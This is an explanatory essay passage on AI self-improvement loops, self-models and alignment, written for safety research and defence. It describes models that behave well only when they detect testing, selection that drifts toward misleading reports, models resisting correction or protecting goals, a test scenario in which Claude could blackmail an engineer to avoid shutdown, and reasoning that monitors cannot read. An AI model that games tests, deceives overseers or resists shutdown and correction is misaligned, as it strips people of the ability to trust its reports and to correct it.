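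The realistic agent in the theory of self-modification reasons in much the same way. This reasoning requires a self-model, but a simple one is enough. It only has to represent that training reinforces the system's current behavior and so affects what the system later becomes. A system could learn the general principle from published descriptions of machine learning and apply it to itself without introspective access.

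If a model reasoned about its future and then gave the expected answer, that would be only weak evidence that the reasoning caused the answer. Training rewards expected answers, so a model that never thought about its future would also learn to give them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing otherwise identical cases in which the model does or doesn't believe that its answer will affect training.

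A loop driven by scores works without this awareness, as AutoML-Zero's search did, because it keeps changes based on the test result, not on the system's assessment of the test.

Awareness of being tested makes a model's score harder to interpret, though. A model that behaves well in realistic tests without this awareness will probably behave well in similar situations elsewhere, but one that can detect when it is being scored might behave well only because of the test. Outsiders can't rule this out even if the model never exploits this ability, because they see the same high score in both cases.

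For example, suppose a model is careless with users' files in 2% of tests. If it cannot recognise tests, users should expect about the same rate. If it instead recognises 80% of the tests and is always careful in those, all the carelessness comes from the remaining 20%, where the rate must be 10%. In ordinary use, where the model doesn't think it is being tested, it would also be careless about 10% of the time. Thousands more tests of the same kind would make the 2% figure more precise but no closer to 10%.

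The error can also affect which version a loop keeps. Suppose an earlier version never recognises tests and is careless 4% of the time everywhere. The loop would replace it with the version that scores 2%, although the replacement is careless more than twice as often in ordinary use. A loop can therefore favour awareness of testing even though the loop doesn't require it and nobody intended it. AISI notes that each generation of AI shapes the next more as AI systems do more of the work. A version chosen by mistake could then help build its successors.

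## What each answer implies for alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Whether these systems need accurate self-knowledge to improve themselves affects which warning signs people should watch for and where in the improvement loop they can intervene.

### If improvement needs no self-model

If automating AI research doesn't require accurate self-modelling, an automated research loop could produce very capable systems that know nothing about themselves, so tests of self-knowledge would give no reliable warning. AutoML-Zero's evolved programs would have failed every such test. Suppose a company plans to tighten its security once a model can predict how edits would change its own behaviour. It might never do so, even if its models became able to break into banks. The company would do better to test for dangerous abilities directly.

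The test and the rule for keeping changes would set the loop's goal. Two companies could run the same agent on the same customer-service software, with one keeping any change that closes complaints faster and the other keeping any change that leaves fewer customers complaining again within a month. After 50 accepted changes, the first company's software might be closing complaints without solving them, although the agent never had that as a goal. The two loops differ only in a few lines of scoring code, and anyone who can edit those lines, including an intruder, can steer the process.

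A system without a self-model has no reason of its own to preserve its values, and the loop preserves only what affects the score. For example, each accepted change might randomly raise or lower an agent's rate of misleading reports by half a percentage point. If the score doesn't depend on this rate, the total shift after 100 changes has a standard deviation of 5 points. If misleading reports also help the score a little, most of the changes will go the same way, and the total could approach 50 points, which would go unnoticed unless someone measured the rate.

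People can correct a scoring function, and its code is much easier to inspect than a neural network, but they can control a test completely and still fail to measure what they care about. A proof that self-improvement needs no self-model also would not show that a particular system lacks one, or that it won't resist correction. Real loops run on language models, which may have acquired goals and some self-knowledge in training even if the loop doesn't need them.

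### If improvement needs an accurate self-model

Tests of self-knowledge would then be useful early indicators. A system that failed a good test could not yet improve itself, although one that passed might lack other necessary abilities. Asking the system to predict the effects of 100 edits to itself, before anyone runs them, would probably be a better test than asking it to notice a planted word. Researchers could compare its predictions with the results, and with the predictions of another model that had read the same files.

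Developers might also slow the process by limiting what a system can learn about itself. They could remove descriptions of its design from its training data and deny it access to its weights and logs. The drawback is that an agent with information about its budget and weaknesses wastes less work and can report its failures more accurately. The limits might also achieve little, because another system could have the same information. Claude and GPT-6 improved a small model by editing its weights, and the small model's limited information about itself made no difference. The limits would have to cover every system involved in the improvement.

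Self-knowledge could also help a system protect its goals, whether good or bad, as with the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. A model that values honest reports might predict that a new memory system would lead it to invent results, and reject the change. A model with bad goals could use the same ability to avoid correction in training. Developers would therefore want to find and correct bad goals before a model can foresee the correction.

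If every self-improving system had to contain an accurate self-model, people might be able to find it and read it. This is easy when the system keeps it in a file, as the hyperagents did with their notes on earlier versions, but much harder when it exists only in a network's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to turn that activity into text. One copy of a model learns to describe a hidden state in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the words have to carry information about the state. Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

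That belief is one small part of a self-model. A description of what a model expects training to do to its goals would be more useful and probably harder to get. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that an observer could instead work out a capable agent's model from its choices, but an agent that recognised what the observer was doing might choose differently.

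Such tools are increasingly needed because what a model writes is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers would also have to be careful about how they used the tool's descriptions. If a loop discarded every version whose description included a plan to protect its goals, it would favour versions with no such plan, but also versions whose plan the tool failed to detect. To avoid this, developers could keep the tool out of the selection rule and use it only to decide when to stop and investigate.

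### If a self-model helps but is not essential

Selection could then gradually favour self-models. In AIDE²'s main run, 7 of 99 proposals succeeded. If a better record of past errors raised that to 8, nobody could detect the benefit in a single run. But over many runs, systems with such records would improve slightly faster, and people would be more likely to build on those systems.

The timing of a self-model's appearance would matter. If a weak system starts to predict the effects of its training, researchers can study this ability while the system's mistakes still do little harm. If the ability appears only after hundreds of unmeasured changes to the system's values, it may help the system protect values that nobody chose. But an early self-model also gives a system more rounds in which to influence its own selection, so early appearance is safer only if people are looking for it and are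 prepared to act.

What a self-model contains and where it is stored matter too. It is useful for an agent to know that its prompts get too long after 40 steps, and people can read this if the agent keeps it in a log. An agent's knowledge that it is more careful when somebody is scoring it is more worrying, especially if that knowledge exists only in the weights. A loop that selects on scores does not distinguish between the two kinds of knowledge if both raise the score.

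A gradual change may go unnoticed because each step is small and new versions can arrive quickly. AIDE² went through its 99 proposals in eight days. Suppose a model recognises 20% of tests as tests, and the rate rises by 1 percentage point with each version. If researchers run 400 trials on each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a comparison with the previous version will rarely reveal the change. After 20 versions, a comparison with the original would show a rise of about 20 points. Developers should therefore keep the original version and repeat the same tests on it.

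### Passing on ability and passing on values

An AI system that builds a successor could pass on its abilities, its values or both. External tests can often measure abilities. If the parent solves 60% of a set of new programming problems and the successor solves 70%, the successor is better at such problems. This comparison doesn't require either system to model itself.

Values are harder to score because they also determine what a system does in situations that nobody has tested. If a successor behaves well in all 1,000 test dilemmas, we can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar ones. We would still know little about how it would behave in other kinds of dilemmas, or when it didn't think it was being tested.

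Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, showed how misleading a good score on such a test can be. Their test put Claude in fictional situations where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
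|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the reasons for behaving well | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show similarly good test results. The model trained on giving advice also did better on a wider automated audit, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on audits kept separate from the training. A loop that selected on the test alone could not have distinguished the two methods, and might have picked the worse one if it happened to score a fraction of a point higher.

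The advice examples also show that a model can help pass on values without examining itself. Claude drafted the advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Claude needed only to understand and apply a document that people had written. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

Self-knowledge did matter in another way. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the fictional situation had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, and the models then described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. A model can evidently learn values as facts about a character without fully treating that character as itself. If a successor learned its maker's values this way, it could describe them accurately and still not act on them.

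Researchers disagree about how well such training carries over to new situations. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced Claude's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. A version trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same on realistic tests. The results may differ because Anthropic's reinforcement learning in its experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which would reinforce what the documents taught, while training in reasoning might not. The companies also used different models and documents, so the results don't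 directly contradict each other.

In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published its more hopeful results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Going through the same training therefore does not guarantee that a successor has its maker's values.

An automated loop can improve some behaviour that reflects values, as well as abilities, as long as somebody has found a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured all ten. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and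 also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic acknowledges in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that the success of alignment research is much harder to measure than these common failures.

Where no such measure exists, a system's knowledge of its own goals might help. But people generally want a successor to have the values they intended, which may differ from the values of the system building it. Suppose a model's constitution requires it to report failed experiments, but the model has learned to leave out embarrassing ones. If it copied its real values into a successor, it would copy this fault too. Self-knowledge would help most if the model could notice the fault and tell people about it, which requires honesty as well as introspection.

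### Keeping the loop correctable

If a loop's goal lies in its test, the most direct safeguard is to keep the test out of the system's reach, for example by putting the scoring code and hidden data on a separate computer that returns only a number. Zhang and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its own evaluation, though their hyperagents could not. Wang and colleagues suggest similar protection for the checks in their Two-Gate rule. But isolation doesn't make a test valid, and a system can slowly adapt to a fixed test through the scores alone. Some tasks, such as writing a good scientific paper, have no benchmark to protect.

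Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, respond to these problems by letting the evaluators improve as well. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. For agents that write scientific papers, the system works like this:

1. One AI reviewer stays unchanged for a whole period and grades every paper.
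2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival reviewers and tests them on papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it scores better on those papers.
4. The system then discards every score that depended on the old reviewer, because the new one applies a different standard.

Papers that the old reviewer accepted can also become test cases, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. This helped the search find reviewers that were equally strict with papers by people and by AI.

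The method also improved coding agents. With added feedback from an evolving code reviewer, the best agent passed 82.1% of tasks kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% when the evaluation was fixed. In paper writing, the share of papers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. A panel of AI reviewers decided which papers to accept, so part of that increase may come from the writers getting better at satisfying AI reviewers.

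The evaluators can change, but human decisions and fixed scoring code still determine which evaluator takes over. If measured scores are within 2 points of the true ones, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the reviewer it replaces. This guarantee covers only agreement with the human decisions, which may themselves be wrong. The agents and their evaluators also share much of their code. In the main coding run, 83% of accepted changes affected parts that both the coder and the reviewer used. Sharing code made the search efficient, but a single fault could lead a coder to make a mistake and a reviewer to miss it.

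*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* instead proposes checking whether a system can still learn from correction. It calls a system teachable if, after any changes the system is allowed to make to itself, new information from people can still change its beliefs and decisions. The paper's simplest example is a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and whose edits to itself gradually reduce the weight it gives to the corrections.

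Developers could test whether corrections work less well on later versions of a system by giving the same corrections to an early version and a later one. Suppose both versions delete users' files by mistake in 4% of runs. After 100 corrections, the early version's rate on new tasks falls to 1%, but the later version's falls only to 3.5%. The two versions would have looked equally safe in an ordinary test before the corrections.

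This proposal is useful whether or not self-improvement needs a self-model. A system with a self-model could foresee that correction would change its goals and make itself harder to correct. A blind search could also produce one that resists correction, if ignoring feedback happened to raise the score. So far, the evidence comes from theory and a small artificial experiment, and the test could fail if a model pretended to accept correction. Making a system easy to correct also makes it easy to corrupt, so it would still matter who could correct it.

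In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that developers should aim for AI that gets better at doing research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments, instead of AI that improves itself without them. They expect this to be safer and faster. People would maintain their understanding of the systems they build, and could notice a change in values that no benchmark measures.

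The claim about speed is the weaker part of their case. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a company that removed it might overtake one that didn't. Chen and colleagues also found that starting their agents with ideas from human researchers did not improve the results. But those agents had benchmarks, and people had decided what the benchmarks should measure. Human judgement is likely to add most where no such benchmark exists, such as in assessing whether a successor has the right values.
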